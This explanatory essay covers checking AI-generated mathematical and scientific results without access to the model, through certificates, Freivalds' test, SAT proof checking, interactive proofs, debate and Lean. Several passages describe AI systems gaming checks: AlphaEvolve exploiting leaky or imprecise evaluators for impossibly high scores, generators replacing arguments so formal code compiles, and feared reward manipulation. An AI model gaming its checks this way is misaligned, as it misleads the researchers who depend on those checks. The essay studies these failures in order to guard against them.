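# Verifying AI-generated scientific claims from their outputs alone

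## What it means to check a result without the model

Verifying an AI-generated scientific claim from its output alone means deciding whether the claim is true without using the AI model that produced it. The checker examines what the developer published and, where necessary, tests the claim against the world. Journal referees have always checked human authors' work this way, since they cannot inspect the authors' thinking either. This has become a practical issue for AI because developers now publish results from closed models, which outsiders cannot download or inspect and sometimes cannot use at all.

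In October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts from an unreleased model that it had given roughly 4,000 problems. The company says it is working to release the model responsibly but has given no date, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. In November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at OpenAI's competitor Anthropic, announced that he had used Anthropic's models to find a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. The computer scientist Aaronson (2026) put the accompanying code at 17.4 million lines of Lean, a language whose proofs a computer can check, in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*.

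Some of these models may stay closed for good. Mills (2026) drew on more than two dozen sources for *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, and Business Today's *'Stop training new models'* describes one option under discussion, which is to limit the strongest systems to enterprise, scientific and mathematical uses. If a developer does this to prevent misuse and keeps publishing results, can outsiders still tell whether the results are right?

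It seems readers could check the proof of the Riemann hypothesis without Claude. Zvi, in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that the communities around Lean and its mathematical library verified the proof, and checking Lean code requires only a computer and the published files. For OpenAI's manuscripts, *Trust, but verify, audit and attribute* (Eigner, Süli and Hollós, 2026) cites the repository's own figure that about 42% of the top-line results have been formalised, meaning translated into a language such as Lean. Readers need some other way to check the rest.

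### What outsiders have in hand

Outsiders who have only a model's outputs can see the published result and whatever the developer chose to release with it. Query access lets them question the model themselves without seeing its weights (the numbers, set in training, that determine its behaviour). They can ask for a missing step, ask for the same result again, or count the model's mistakes on problems whose answers they already know. People who have the weights can do all of this on their own machines, without the developer's permission, and can also examine or alter the model's internal workings.

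OpenAI's October release included the model's outputs but not its name or the prompts. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that the release also included summaries of some of the model's reasoning, estimates of the computing power and statistics on the number of problems attempted. These additional details concern a result's provenance, meaning how it came about, from which data, with what human help and after how many attempts. Outsiders have to take the developer's word for them. An output-only check doesn't need them, because it uses only the published result and the world.

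### Claim, artefact and verdict

Eigner and colleagues distinguish three things that people conflate when they talk about a "check". The claim is what the author asserts, in words, formulas or tables. The artefact is the object that somebody tests, such as a formal theorem, a statistical script or a sample of a material. The verdict is the result of the test, such as "proof accepted" or "p < 0.05". A sound tool ensures that the verdict is correct for the artefact, but it does not ensure that the artefact matches the claim.

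A small trial of theirs tested the claim that the largest value of *x*e<sup>−*x*</sup>, for *x* from zero upwards, is 0.37. The true maximum is 1/e, or 0.36788 to five places, so the claim is false if the author meant exactly 0.37 and true if the author meant a rounded figure. Lean confirmed both results, but only the author can say which reading was intended. The same problem arises in statistics when a script runs a different test from the one in the paper or excludes different subjects. For formal proofs, Gasarch (2026), in *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts*, raises the worry that Lean might verify a theorem other than the intended one.

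A check can also pass a wrong result (a false acceptance) or fail a right one (a false rejection). Eigner and colleagues cite an example of false acceptance from software testing. When researchers made the tests of a standard programming benchmark more thorough, a substantial share of the AI-written solutions that had counted as correct failed. The same trial came close to a false rejection. The direct test in MATLAB, a program for numerical and symbolic computation, of whether 6 divides *n*³ − *n* for every natural number *n* returned "Unable to prove". The other tools proved the statement, so anyone who had read "Unable to prove" as "wrong" would have rejected a correct result.

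The false-acceptance rate is the share of wrong results that a check lets through. It differs from the share of passing results that are wrong, which also depends on how often the source makes mistakes.

### The asymmetry as a ratio of costs

If checking a result cost as much as finding it, outsiders without the model would have to redo the research. The useful case is the one in which checking costs much less, the verification-generation asymmetry, and it is convenient to write it as a ratio:

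*R* = cost of finding the result ÷ cost of checking it

A simple way to find two whole numbers larger than 1 whose product is 10,403 is to divide it by each prime in order, starting with 2, 3, 5 and 7. None of the 25 primes below 100 divides it evenly, but the 26th prime, 101, goes in exactly 103 times. Finding the answer therefore takes 26 divisions, while checking it takes one multiplication, 101 × 103 = 10,403. If every operation counts equally, *R* is 26.

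That figure depends on how the finder looked for the factors. A person who notices that 10,403 is one less than 102² can immediately factor it as (102 − 1) × (102 + 1), and *R* falls to about 1.

*R* also depends on the claim and the check. Suppose the claim is that no whole number from 2 to 100 divides 10,403. The obvious check repeats the original work of dividing by each of the 25 primes below 100. But if the author publishes the factors 101 and 103 with the claim, a reader can multiply them and confirm that both are prime by dividing each by 2, 3, 5 and 7. Because a number has only one factorisation into primes, this shows that no number from 2 to 100 divides 10,403, and it takes nine operations instead of 25. The factors act as a certificate, meaning data published with an answer that lets anyone confirm it by a fixed, shorter procedure. Since *R* can change while the claim stays the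 same, it makes little sense to call a whole field, such as mathematics, easy or hard to check.

The factors of a large number can be much easier to check than to find. Cook, in *Asymmetric generation / verification costs*, gives the example of the product of two 1,000-digit primes. Confirming the factors takes a split second, but finding them is practically impossible, and the security of the internet depends on this difference. Cook gives other examples of certificates, including some for optimisation problems, where finding the best solution may take a powerful computer but a phone may be able to confirm that it is the best. He adds that it is usually harder to certify that a problem has no solution, because a search may have failed only because it wasn't thorough enough.

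In other cases *R* is close to 1 or below it. Wei's *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* points out that adding two 900-digit numbers takes as long to check as to do, and a new diet takes one sentence to propose and years to test. *R* can also fall below 1 in everyday research work. *A Visionary Look at Vibe Researching* (2026) argues that reviewing someone else's 200-line script takes more effort than writing one, because the reviewer has to reconstruct the author's logic before judging it. *R* is higher for looking things up. *Pushing Test-Time Scaling Limits of Deep Search with Asymmetric Verification* (2025) counted the tool calls that AI models used to search for answers and to verify them. Verifying took fewer calls than searching in most of the research tasks, and the asymmetry was larger for the harder ones.

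*R* is hard to quantify in practice for two reasons. First, producing and checking a result may take different kinds of effort. OpenAI's mathematical results took about three hours of computing each on average, according to Free Press Journal, while experts typically need months or years to review a major result, according to IBTimes Australia. Computer hours do not convert neatly into expert months, but where a human has to read the proof, checking it now likely takes more effort than producing it. Second, the effort may recur. *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs* (2026) observes that an author structures an argument once, but every later reader has to reconstruct it.

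Wei notes that preparing an answer key, or a good set of tests for a program, makes every later check easy. If the preparation takes effort *F* and serves *n* results, and each run of the check takes effort *c*, the average effort per result is *F*/*n* + *c*. A check that takes a lot of work to build can therefore be worth building for 700 manuscripts even if it wouldn't be for one.

### NP, and what rests on a conjecture

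In computer science, the class NP makes "easy to check" precise. It consists of yes-or-no questions for which every "yes" has a short certificate that a fixed procedure can check quickly. "Quickly" means the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the question. For example, "Does any number from 2 to 102 divide 10,403?" is such a question, and 101 is its certificate. The class P consists of the questions that a computer can answer quickly without a certificate. Everything in P is also in NP, since a checker can ignore the certificate and work out the answer.

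The P versus NP problem is whether NP contains anything beyond P. Basu and Sabin (2026), in *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets*, explain it with Sudoku, where finding the solution can be painstaking but checking a finished grid takes seconds. As of late November 2026, nobody had published a proof either way. Most computer scientists believe that P and NP differ, and Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, put the probability at 96%. He had lowered his estimate from 97% to 95% after OpenAI and Anthropic refuted a stronger conjecture about how slow the hard problems must be, then raised it a point when both companies proved an algebraic analogue of P ≠ NP. The general gap between finding and checking therefore rests on an unproven conjecture.

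Output-only checking does not depend on whether P equals NP. If the two are equal, certificates would be as easy to check as before. They would also become easier to find, at least in theory, so outsiders would have less need of the closed model, though Basu and Sabin stress that a proof need not supply a usable shortcut. A proof that P differs from NP would concern worst cases. Easy instances, such as factoring 10,403, would remain easy, and the proof would not on its own show that factoring is hard.

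### Is checking easier in general?

Wei uses this asymmetry to make a prediction he calls verifier's law: the ease of training an AI on a task is "proportional to how verifiable the task is". The reason is that reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task many times and receives a reward for good attempts, requires a way to check those attempts. Wei names five conditions: people agree on what a good solution is, a check takes seconds, many checks can run at once, the result of a check closely tracks the quality of the solution, and solutions can be ranked by quality. Packing 11 unit hexagons into the smallest possible larger hexagon, the kind of problem Google's AlphaEvolve works on, meets all five. The Decoder's *OpenAI promises a “much better version” of its Olympic math gold model* reports that Andrej Karpathy, formerly of OpenAI and Tesla, makes much the same argument about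 which jobs AI will automate.

The evidence for the law is weaker than the word "law" suggests. Wei points out that most benchmarks have been easy to check and that AI has so far solved most of them. But he also says that a benchmark without the first four properties would struggle to become popular, so existing benchmarks include few hard-to-check tasks and cannot show how AI does on them. If the law is roughly right, closed models will be strongest where good checks already exist, which helps outsiders. Outsiders also do not need all five conditions. Someone with a single important claim to settle can spend a month on it and does not need a ranking. They still need agreement about what counts as right, and a check with few false acceptances and false rejections.

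John Wentworth, a researcher in AI alignment, disputes the broader claim that checking is easier than finding. He argues that people take this intuition from NP, which contains only problems whose solutions are easy to check, so it doesn't show that checking is easier in general. His counterexample is computer programs that halt, meaning that they eventually stop. Writing one is trivial, but no procedure can determine for every program whether it halts.

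Commenters replied that a checker can refuse a result that is hard to check. If a customer orders a pile of sand more than six inches tall and gets one that exceeds six inches by a millionth of an inch, they can ask for a taller pile instead of measuring it. Similarly, a checker who receives a program whose halting depends on a deep question of logic can demand one that obviously halts. Wentworth answered that this fails against an adversary who looks for candidates that seem obviously fine but are not. The checker has to be right about every possible submission, because the adversary only needs to get one past them. His critic thought that flaws, such as security holes in software, are usually easy to confirm once somebody points them out, and that other AI systems could do this. That is a fair reply about any particular flaw, but, as another commenter noted, it does not help with the claim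 that no flaws remain.

How hard a result is to check depends on what the checker receives. Given only a program, whether it halts may be undecidable in general, but checking whether a given text proves that it halts is routine. For a fixed question, and with a free choice among sound and complete proof systems, checking never has to be harder than finding if the checker has the finder's method, because the checker can ignore the proof and run that method again. Outsiders do not have the method when the model is closed, so this argument does not apply to them.

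The number 10,403 illustrates the dispute. Multiplying the primes 101 and 103 produces it in one step, and whoever does so knows that it has exactly two prime factors. A reader who gets only the number has to factor it to confirm this, while a reader who also gets the factors only has to check that they are prime and multiply them.

Wentworth's argument establishes that checking is not always easy, and that an object without supporting proof can take more work to check than to make. The replies establish that checking can be easy for people who can insist on a certificate and reject whatever is unclear. The level of access matters here because a checker who can query the model can return a bad candidate and ask for another. A checker who has only the outputs can refuse an unclear result, but the claim then stays undecided until the developer publishes something better. For some claims, such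 as the long-term safety of a drug, there may be no certificate to ask for.

### Honest error and optimisation against the check

How seriously to take Wentworth's adversary depends on where the wrong results come from. Honest errors aren't designed to get past the check. For example, *AI for Auto-Research* (2026) mentions generated code that runs successfully but implements the wrong algorithm. If a check caught 99% of such errors in the past, it will probably catch about the same share in future, as long as the errors stay of the same kind.

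A generator that optimises against the check produces errors that the check misses, even without any intention to deceive. Eigner and colleagues describe an AI that translates a mathematical argument into Lean and keeps revising until the code compiles. If compiling is the only measure of success, replacing the author's argument scores as well as translating it. Training can have the same effect on a larger scale, and NDTV Profit's *'Will Be Able To Trick Us'* reports that researchers fear more capable models will learn to manipulate the rewards in reinforcement learning.

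Repeated attempts can defeat an imperfect check even if the generator learns nothing from its failures. If the check has a false-acceptance rate of *a*, and a generator submits *k* wrong candidates whose chances of passing are independent, the probability that at least one passes is 1 − (1 − *a*)<sup>*k*</sup>. With *a* at 1%, this is 63% after 100 attempts and over 99% after 500. A reader who sees only the candidate that passed will badly overestimate the check's reliability. A generator that had learned the check's weak points would need fewer attempts.

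When *a* is zero, retrying does no harm. No number of attempts will make 101 × 105 equal 10,403. This is the reason to pair an untrusted finder with a small trusted checker, as Eigner and colleagues recommend. A mistake by the finder can make the check fail, but cannot make a false statement pass. This protection covers only the artefact, not the step from claim to artefact. For that step, they propose freezing the list of claims before any tool runs, so that nobody can swap in an easier claim. They also warn against relying on agreement among several AI systems about what a claim means, since all of them may have misread it in the same way.

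## Constructions and computations that can be rechecked directly

The easiest AI-generated results to check are those where the answer itself contains everything a reader needs to confirm it, as the factors of 10,403 do. A more useful example is a rule for multiplying matrices, which are rectangular tables of numbers. Suppose one matrix has rows (*a*, *b*) and (*c*, *d*), and another has rows (*e*, *f*) and (*g*, *h*). Their product has rows (*ae* + *bg*, *af* + *bh*) and (*ce* + *dg*, *cf* + *dh*), so computing it directly takes eight multiplications. In 1969 the mathematician Volker Strassen published a rule that takes seven. In slightly different notation, Dumas, Pernet and Sedoglavic (2025), in *A non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4x4 matrices using 48 non-complex multiplications*, give the seven products as:

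- *p*₁ = *a*(*f* − *h*)
- *p*₂ = (*a* + *b*)*h*
- *p*₃ = (*c* + *d*)*e*
- *p*₄ = (*b* − *d*)(*g* + *h*)
- *p*₅ = (*a* + *d*)(*e* + *h*)
- *p*₆ = *d*(*g* − *e*)
- *p*₇ = (*c* − *a*)(*e* + *f*)

The top row of the answer is then *p*₅ + *p*₄ − *p*₂ + *p*₆ and *p*₁ + *p*₂, and the bottom row is *p*₃ + *p*₆ and *p*₅ + *p*₇ + *p*₁ − *p*₃.

A reader can check the rule by expanding the brackets. The top right entry is *af* − *ah* + *ah* + *bh*, which simplifies to *af* + *bh*, as required. The top left entry expands to (*ae* + *ah* + *de* + *dh*) + (*bg* + *bh* − *dg* − *dh*) − (*ah* + *bh*) + (*dg* − *de*). Ten of the twelve terms cancel in pairs, leaving *ae* + *bg*. The bottom row works the same way. A few minutes of algebra therefore prove the rule for all numbers, without showing the reader how Strassen found it.

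The letter from the first matrix stays on the left in every term, so the rule still works when the letters stand for matrices, where the order of multiplication matters. Multiplying two 4×4 matrices by cutting each into four 2×2 blocks and applying the rule twice takes 7 × 7 = 49 multiplications instead of 64.

### AlphaEvolve's 48 multiplications

AlphaEvolve is a Google DeepMind system in which language models repeatedly rewrite a program while an evaluator, code supplied by the user, scores each version. In *AlphaEvolve*, Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025) report that the system found a way to multiply two 4×4 complex matrices with 48 multiplications, one fewer than Strassen's rule needs. Using one fewer matters because the method can be applied to blocks within blocks. According to *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026), multiplying two *N*×*N* matrices this way takes about *N*<sup>2.792</sup>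 operations, compared with about *N*<sup>2.81</sup> for Strassen's rule.

An outsider can confirm the result from the scheme's weights alone. Each of the 48 products is a weighted sum of the first matrix's 16 entries times a weighted sum of the second's, and it contributes with some weight to each of the answer's 16 entries. Each product therefore has 48 weights, for a total of 48 × 48 = 2,304, which DeepMind published in a notebook. Expanding the brackets gives 16 × 16 × 16 = 4,096 coefficients, of which 64 must equal 1 and the other 4,032 must equal 0. The check takes roughly 400,000 multiplications, which a laptop can do almost instantly.

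Outsiders can sometimes improve a result as well as check it. Dumas and colleagues used only the published scheme to find a change of coordinates that removes the complex numbers. This gave them a 48-multiplication rule with ordinary fractions that works wherever one can divide by two.

Checking the algebra does not establish that the result is new, and readers need to know the literature to judge that. Novikov and colleagues call it the first improvement on Strassen in this setting in 56 years, but Dumas and colleagues mention in a footnote that another group had announced a similar result earlier. They also note that 47 multiplications were already known to be enough in number systems where 1 + 1 = 0.

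### A construction proves a bound

Checking the scheme shows that 48 multiplications are enough, but not whether 47 would do for complex numbers. In most problems that ask for the best possible object, checking a construction likewise doesn't show whether a better one exists. One example is finding the kissing number, the largest number of equal spheres that can touch a central sphere of the same size without overlapping. It is 6 for circles in the plane and 12 for spheres in three dimensions. In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025) applied AlphaEvolve to 67 mathematical problems and report that it found an arrangement of 593 spheres in 11 dimensions, where the previous best was 592.

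Anyone with the coordinates can confirm the arrangement of 593 spheres by measuring the distances between all 175,528 pairs. But the best proven upper limit is 868, so the true kissing number could be anywhere from 593 to 868. Lowering the limit requires an argument that covers every possible arrangement, and the team had no framework for getting strong arguments of that kind from AlphaEvolve. In eight dimensions, a known arrangement of 240 spheres matches the proven upper limit, so the kissing number is exactly 240.

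Another of their problems was to write *N*! (the product of all whole numbers from 1 to *N*) as a product of *N* factors, with the smallest factor as large as possible. AlphaEvolve raised the smallest factor from 56 to 59 for *N* = 200, and from 133 to 134 for *N* = 450. Other researchers later used integer programming, a method that can rule out better solutions, to show that the optimum is 59 for *N* = 200 but 137 for *N* = 450. Multiplying the factors together confirms that both of AlphaEvolve's factorizations are valid, but doesn't show whether either is optimal.

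Correct constructions can also mislead people about a general pattern. In a problem about sets of numbers with few distinct sums and products, AlphaEvolve produced examples that slightly beat the expected growth rate. Georgiev and colleagues concluded that this happened because the sets were small, and that the advantage would become negligible for larger ones. Anyone who checked the examples and then claimed a better growth rate would probably have been wrong. For this reason, *Evolving Local Corrections for Global Constructions in Combinatorics* (2026), which used AlphaEvolve on three other problems, relies on human mathematicians to get from finite test cases to a theorem.

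When a search fails, outsiders have even less to check. AlphaEvolve found no counterexample to Sidorenko's conjecture, an open problem about patterns in networks, so the result contains no object they can test.

### Loose evaluators and exact arithmetic

Even when there is an object to test, the test may be faulty. The first problem Georgiev and colleagues tried was to find a function that overlaps strongly with shifted copies of itself. Their evaluator estimated the overlap by numerical integration, which approximates an area from a function's values at a limited number of points. AlphaEvolve could propose any function, and it always ended up with a highly irregular one for which the approximation was inaccurate, resulting in "impossibly high scores".

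Suppose an evaluator estimates the average of a function between 0 and 1 from its values at 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1. It will report an average of 100 for a function that equals 100 at those 11 points and 0 everywhere else, although the true average is 0. The overlap problem had some protection against such errors because mathematicians had already proved that the true value could not exceed 0.411. The kissing number in 11 dimensions has a much looser limit, so a faulty evaluator could report 700 spheres without contradicting any theorem.

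The team says it would now allow only bounded step functions that are constant on intervals of a fixed width. This removes the approximation. The overlap of such a function with its shifted copy varies linearly between whole-step shifts, so a computer can find the minimum by checking a finite list of shifts.

Conditions that must hold everywhere cause similar problems. An evaluator that tests a function only at multiples of 0.1 would accept (*x* − 0.51)(*x* − 0.59) as positive everywhere, even though it is negative between 0.51 and 0.59. The team reports that AlphaEvolve exploited "leaky" checks of this kind, as well as evaluators that relied on unreliable answers from cheap language models.

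Rounding can also make a check unreliable. Computers usually store numbers in floating point, which keeps a limited number of digits, so 0.1 + 0.2 comes out slightly above 0.3. Rational arithmetic avoids this by storing whole-number fractions such as 3/10, but it is slower. For a problem about functions and their Fourier transforms, the researchers compared a fast floating-point evaluator with a more reliable one that used fractions. For a related problem about packing spheres, they could not define the evaluator without extended precision and fractions.

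Outsiders are in a better position than the developer to check a construction. A search has to score a huge number of candidates, so speed matters, while an outsider tests only the final construction and can use exact arithmetic. Outsiders should also write their own test if possible, since the search may have found weak points in the developer's. Someone still has to make sure that the new test measures the right thing, which *Evolving Local Corrections for Global Constructions in Combinatorics* lists among the mathematician's jobs.

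Some approximate answers can be turned into exact ones. For the kissing problem, the researchers added up the overlaps between spheres and accepted a total below about 10<sup>−20</sup>, because simple mathematical results then guarantee a valid arrangement nearby. One way to confirm an arrangement exactly is to give each centre's direction as a point with whole-number coordinates. If no two points are closer together than the farthest point is from the origin, the angle between any two is at least 60 degrees, and spheres placed in those directions don't overlap. The squared distances are whole numbers, so comparing them involves no rounding.

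Georgiev and colleagues' results on spherical designs are less secure. A spherical design is a set of points on a sphere chosen so that every polynomial up to some degree has the same average over the points as over the whole sphere. AlphaEvolve found sets that appear to improve on the literature, with errors below 10<sup>−8</sup>. But the definition requires an error of exactly zero, and a small floating-point error does not prove that. They describe these sets as candidates and leave certifying them to future work.

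### Freivalds' test

Strassen's rule is a formula that holds for all matrices. Often a developer instead publishes the result of one particular computation, such as a matrix *C* that is supposed to be the product of two given matrices *A* and *B*. For two *n*×*n* matrices, the standard way to recompute the product takes *n*³ multiplications. In 1977 the Latvian computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds showed how to check it with far fewer:

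1. Choose a vector *r*, a column of *n* numbers, by setting each number to 0 or 1 with a fair coin.
2. Compute *Br*, and multiply the result by *A* to get *A*(*Br*).
3. Compute *Cr*.
4. Reject *C* if *A*(*Br*) and *Cr* differ, and accept it if they agree.

Each trial takes three matrix-vector multiplications, or about 3*n*² ordinary multiplications. The test always accepts a correct *C*. *Gaussian Variant of Freivalds' Algorithm for Efficient and Reliable Matrix Product Verification* (2017) puts the probability of accepting a wrong *C* at no more than 1/2.

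To see why, suppose that *AB* − *C* has a nonzero entry in column *j*. Multiplying that entry's row by *r* gives the entry times the *j*th number of *r*, plus a remainder that doesn't depend on that number. Changing the *j*th number from 0 to 1 therefore changes the result, so at most one of the two choices can give zero and hide the error. For instance, if *A* has rows (1, 2) and (3, 4) and *B* has rows (5, 6) and (7, 8), the true product has rows (19, 22) and (43, 50). If *C* has 51 in place of 50, the vectors (0, 1) and (1, 1) expose the mistake, while (0, 0) and (1, 0) miss it.

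Each repetition of the test with a new random vector halves the error bound. When *n* is 10,000, one trial takes 300 million multiplications and 20 trials take 6 billion. Recomputing the product in the standard way takes a trillion, so *R* is about 167. The chance that a wrong *C* passes all 20 trials is at most 1 in 2<sup>20</sup>, which is less than one in a million.

This bound holds for every wrong *C*, including one designed to pass, as long as the checker draws the vectors after *C* is fixed. A generator that knew the vectors in advance could choose errors that they miss. Fixed checksums have this weakness, and *Gaussian Variant of Freivalds' Algorithm* points out that one well-known scheme leaves infinitely many error patterns undetectable. Repeated attempts raise the chance that a wrong matrix passes, but with 40 trials per matrix, the chance that any of a million wrong ones passes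 is only about one in a million.

*On Nondeterministic Derandomization of Freivalds' Algorithm* (2018) reports that no known method without randomness is similarly fast. Drawing *r* from a larger set of numbers can reduce the number of trials needed. If the entries belong to a finite number system and the checker draws *r* from all of it, the error of a single trial is at most one divided by the size of the system, according to *Maverick* (2026), a paper on checking language-model computations run on other people's machines. *Maverick* also notes that the test saves nothing when the original task is to multiply a matrix by a single vector. Checking then takes as much computation as doing the task, and *R* is about 1.

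### Certifying algorithms and proofs that no solution exists

Gasieniec (2016), in *Efficiently Correcting Matrix Products*, credits Freivalds with opening up the study of certifying algorithms, which return a certificate along with each answer.

For example, a program might report that the greatest common divisor of 10,403 and 10,201 is 101. If it also returns 51 and −52, a reader can confirm that 51 × 10,403 − 52 × 10,201 = 101. Any number that divides both 10,403 and 10,201 must also divide the left side, so it must divide 101. Since 101 divides both, it is the greatest common divisor.

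Some certifying algorithms provide evidence for "no" as well as "yes". For example, a program might check whether a group of people can be split between two rooms so that no two friends share a room. If they can, the program returns the split as the certificate. If they can't, it can return a ring with an odd number of people in which each is friends with the next, because such a ring can't be split this way.

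For many harder problems, proving that no solution exists takes much longer. SAT solvers are programs that search for true-or-false values of variables that satisfy every condition in a set. If a solver finds a solution, anyone can check it against each condition. If the solver determines that no solution exists, it can output a list of reasoning steps that ends in a contradiction, and a separate program can check each step. For example, the four conditions "*x* or *y*", "*x* or not *y*", "not *x* or *y*" and "not *x* or not *y*" have no solution, because the first two imply *x* and the last two imply not *x*. Real proofs use similar steps but may need billions of them.

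One of the largest proofs that can be rechecked directly is about Pythagorean triples, which are whole numbers such as 3, 4 and 5 with 3² + 4² = 5². In *Solving and Verifying the Boolean Pythagorean Triples Problem via Cube-and-Conquer*, Heule, Kullmann and Marek (2016) proved that one cannot colour every positive whole number red or blue without making some triple all one colour. The computation took about two days on 800 processor cores. A valid colouring exists for the numbers up to 7,824 but not for those up to 7,825. The colouring up to 7,824 needs one bit per number and fits in less than a kilobyte, while the proof that none exists up to 7,825 takes up almost 200 terabytes. The researchers published a 68-gigabyte compressed certificate from which others can rebuild the full proof.

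Checking this proof took more processor time than finding it. *Efficient Certified Resolution Proof Checking* (2016) reports that solving the problem again took 508 days of processor time, while converting the proof to a more detailed format took 871 days and checking it took 2,608 days. Counting both conversion and checking, *R* is about 0.15. The detailed version filled 389 terabytes. The team used an early version of its checker, so a faster one would improve the ratio. The check made the result more trustworthy because the team had formally verified the checker, meaning that they had proved its code correct. They add that the result still depends on whether the true-or-false conditions correctly express the original problem, which is another example of the gap between claim and artefact.

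A developer with a closed model could publish an unsatisfiability proof that anyone may check in principle, but that is too big to check without a large computer. The proof's size depends partly on the method used. A shorter proof of the same theorem may exist, but outsiders can't count on finding it.

### What query access adds

All the checks so far work on a published file. A checker who can also question the model can verify more, at least in theory. In an interactive proof, a checker with limited computing time questions an untrusted prover that may be very powerful. An honest prover can convince the checker of a true claim, but any prover has only a small probability of convincing the checker of a false one, and the checker can reduce that probability by repeating the procedure.

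In 1990 Adi Shamir proved that IP = PSPACE. IP is the class of yes-or-no questions that have interactive proofs, and PSPACE is the class that a computer can answer with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. PSPACE contains NP, and most computer scientists believe it also contains many questions outside NP, such as whether the player to move can force a win from a given position in the board game Hex. No short certificate is known for such questions in general, because a winning strategy has to cover every reply by the opponent.

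The method turns the claim into one about a sum of a formula's values, then tests the formula at random points. Suppose a prover claims that the values of *xy* + *x* + 1, with *x* and *y* each 0 or 1, add up to 7. The prover and the checker keep only remainders after dividing by 101. The checker asks for the sum over *y* as a formula in *x*, and an honest prover answers 3*x* + 2. The checker confirms that its values at 0 and 1, which are 2 and 5, add up to 7. The checker then picks a random *x*, say 10, for which the formula gives 32, and asks for the original formula at *x* = 10. The prover answers 10*y* + 11, and the checker confirms that its values at 0 and 1, which are 11 and 21, add up to 32. Finally, the checker picks a random *y*, say 7, and confirms that 10*y* + 11 and the original formula both give 81.

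A prover who claimed a total of 8 would have to start by sending a wrong formula. Two different straight-line formulas agree for at most one of the 101 possible values of *x*, so the error would almost certainly carry over into the next round, and the checker would eventually catch it by computing the true value. Adding four values directly would be quicker, but with 50 variables the sum has about 10<sup>15</sup> terms, and the checker still needs only 50 rounds.

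The checker needs query access because its random choices have to come after the prover's answers. Cryptographers can replace the checker's questions with numbers computed from the prover's own messages. A developer could then publish a complete proof, but its security would depend on cryptographic assumptions. A bigger obstacle is that these methods apply to precisely defined computations, while most scientific arguments are written in ordinary language.

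Debate is an attempt to extend the idea to such arguments. Two AI models argue opposite sides of a question in front of a judge who could not settle it alone. In a simple recursive version, debater A breaks the claim into smaller claims, debater B picks the one it considers wrong, and they repeat this until the remaining claim is small enough for the judge to check. If the original claim is false, at least one of the smaller claims must be false, so an honest B should be able to win by finding it.

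*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) explains how this can fail. A may divide the claim so that only one piece is wrong and neither debater can feasibly work out which. This is the problem of obfuscated arguments, and the standard example is testing whether a number is prime. Suppose A claims that 10,403 is prime because it has no factor from 2 to 11, none from 12 to 21, and so on up to the range from 92 to 101. Only the last statement is false. B can find the factor 101 here, but couldn't find a factor if the number were the product of two 1,000-digit primes. B could still show with a fast test that the larger number isn't prime, but couldn't point to the faulty step. Making B lose in this case would reward bad arguments, but letting B win merely by insisting that there is a mistake somewhere would defeat good arguments as well.

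The paper proposes that B estimate how likely each smaller claim is to be true, instead of finding the false one. In the example with ten ranges, B could give each statement a 90% chance of being true. Together these estimates imply that one of the ten is probably false, which is enough to reject A's conclusion. A can challenge an estimate as too high or too low, but gains nothing by doing so without knowing which range contains the factor. The authors prove that, under certain assumptions about the stability of the argument, an honest debater can win with about as much computation as its opponent.

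This guarantee is theoretical and depends on B being roughly as capable as A. Outsiders who can query a closed model could use it as A, but their own best model may be too weak to serve as B. They could use a second copy of the closed model as B, but then they would have to trust that the copy is playing as well as it can.

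## Proofs checked by a proof assistant

Few theorems have a certificate as short as a pair of factors, but a complete proof can also serve as a certificate if its author writes it in a language precise enough for a computer to check every step. A proof assistant is a program for writing and checking such proofs. Most recent AI results with formal proofs use the proof assistant Lean and its library, Mathlib, which supplies definitions and theorems from many areas of mathematics.

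### From manuscript to verdict

Suppose a manuscript claims that the sum of two even numbers is even. The first step is to state this in Lean:

```
theorem even_sum (a b : ℕ)
    (ha : ∃ k, a = 2 * k) (hb : ∃ m, b = 2 * m) :
    ∃ n, a + b = 2 * n
```

In words, if *a* is twice some whole number *k* and *b* is twice some whole number *m*, then *a* + *b* is twice some whole number *n*. The conditions come before the last colon, and the conclusion comes after it.

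The second step is the proof, which has to give a suitable *n*. Here *n* = *k* + *m* works, because 2*k* + 2*m* = 2(*k* + *m*). For longer proofs, authors write short commands that Lean automatically expands into one fully detailed expression.

In the third step, Lean's kernel, a small trusted program, checks that expression against the statement. It applies a fixed set of logical rules and rejects any step that breaks them, so readers don't need to trust the AI or the automation.

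The fourth step is to look for gaps. An author can write "sorry" in place of a missing proof, and Lean will give a warning but treat the statement as proved. A text search will find the word, but it is safer to have Lean list the theorem's axioms, meaning everything it assumes without proof. If any part of the proof relies on a "sorry", the list includes `sorryAx`.

Most formal proofs use only Lean's three standard axioms. For example, *Leray–Hopf weak existence in Lean*, which formalises an older result about fluids, reports only these three for each of its four main theorems. `propext` treats two statements as equal if each implies the other, `Classical.choice` picks an element from any non-empty collection, and `Quot.sound` lets authors treat equivalent objects as the same object. In guidance on judging AI-written proofs, Rute (2025) accepts that an additional axiom may stand for an earlier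 result that is too hard to formalise, but warns that each one makes a proof "twice as hard to trust".

The axiom list does not reveal bad conditions in the theorem itself. A theorem about a number that is both less than 3 and greater than 5 can have any conclusion, even 0 = 1, because no such number exists. The kernel will accept it, and the axiom list will look normal. Rute mentions contradictory conditions among the simpler ways an AI can make a worthless proof look convincing. So the last step is for someone to read the formal statement and compare it with the manuscript's claim.

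Until recently, writing formal proofs took too much work for this method to be practical for most new results. Cook (2026), in *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about*, calls the work "excruciatingly tedious". AI models have greatly reduced this work, and rechecking a finished proof takes very little computing time. Lean Kernel Arena's *Test "mathlib"*, part of a site that compares programs for checking Lean proofs, reports that the official kernel rechecks all of Mathlib in 34 minutes.

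### What readers still have to trust

A bug in the kernel could cause it to accept a false theorem. The usual way to demonstrate such a bug is to prove "False", Lean's name for a statement that can never hold, because every other statement follows from it.

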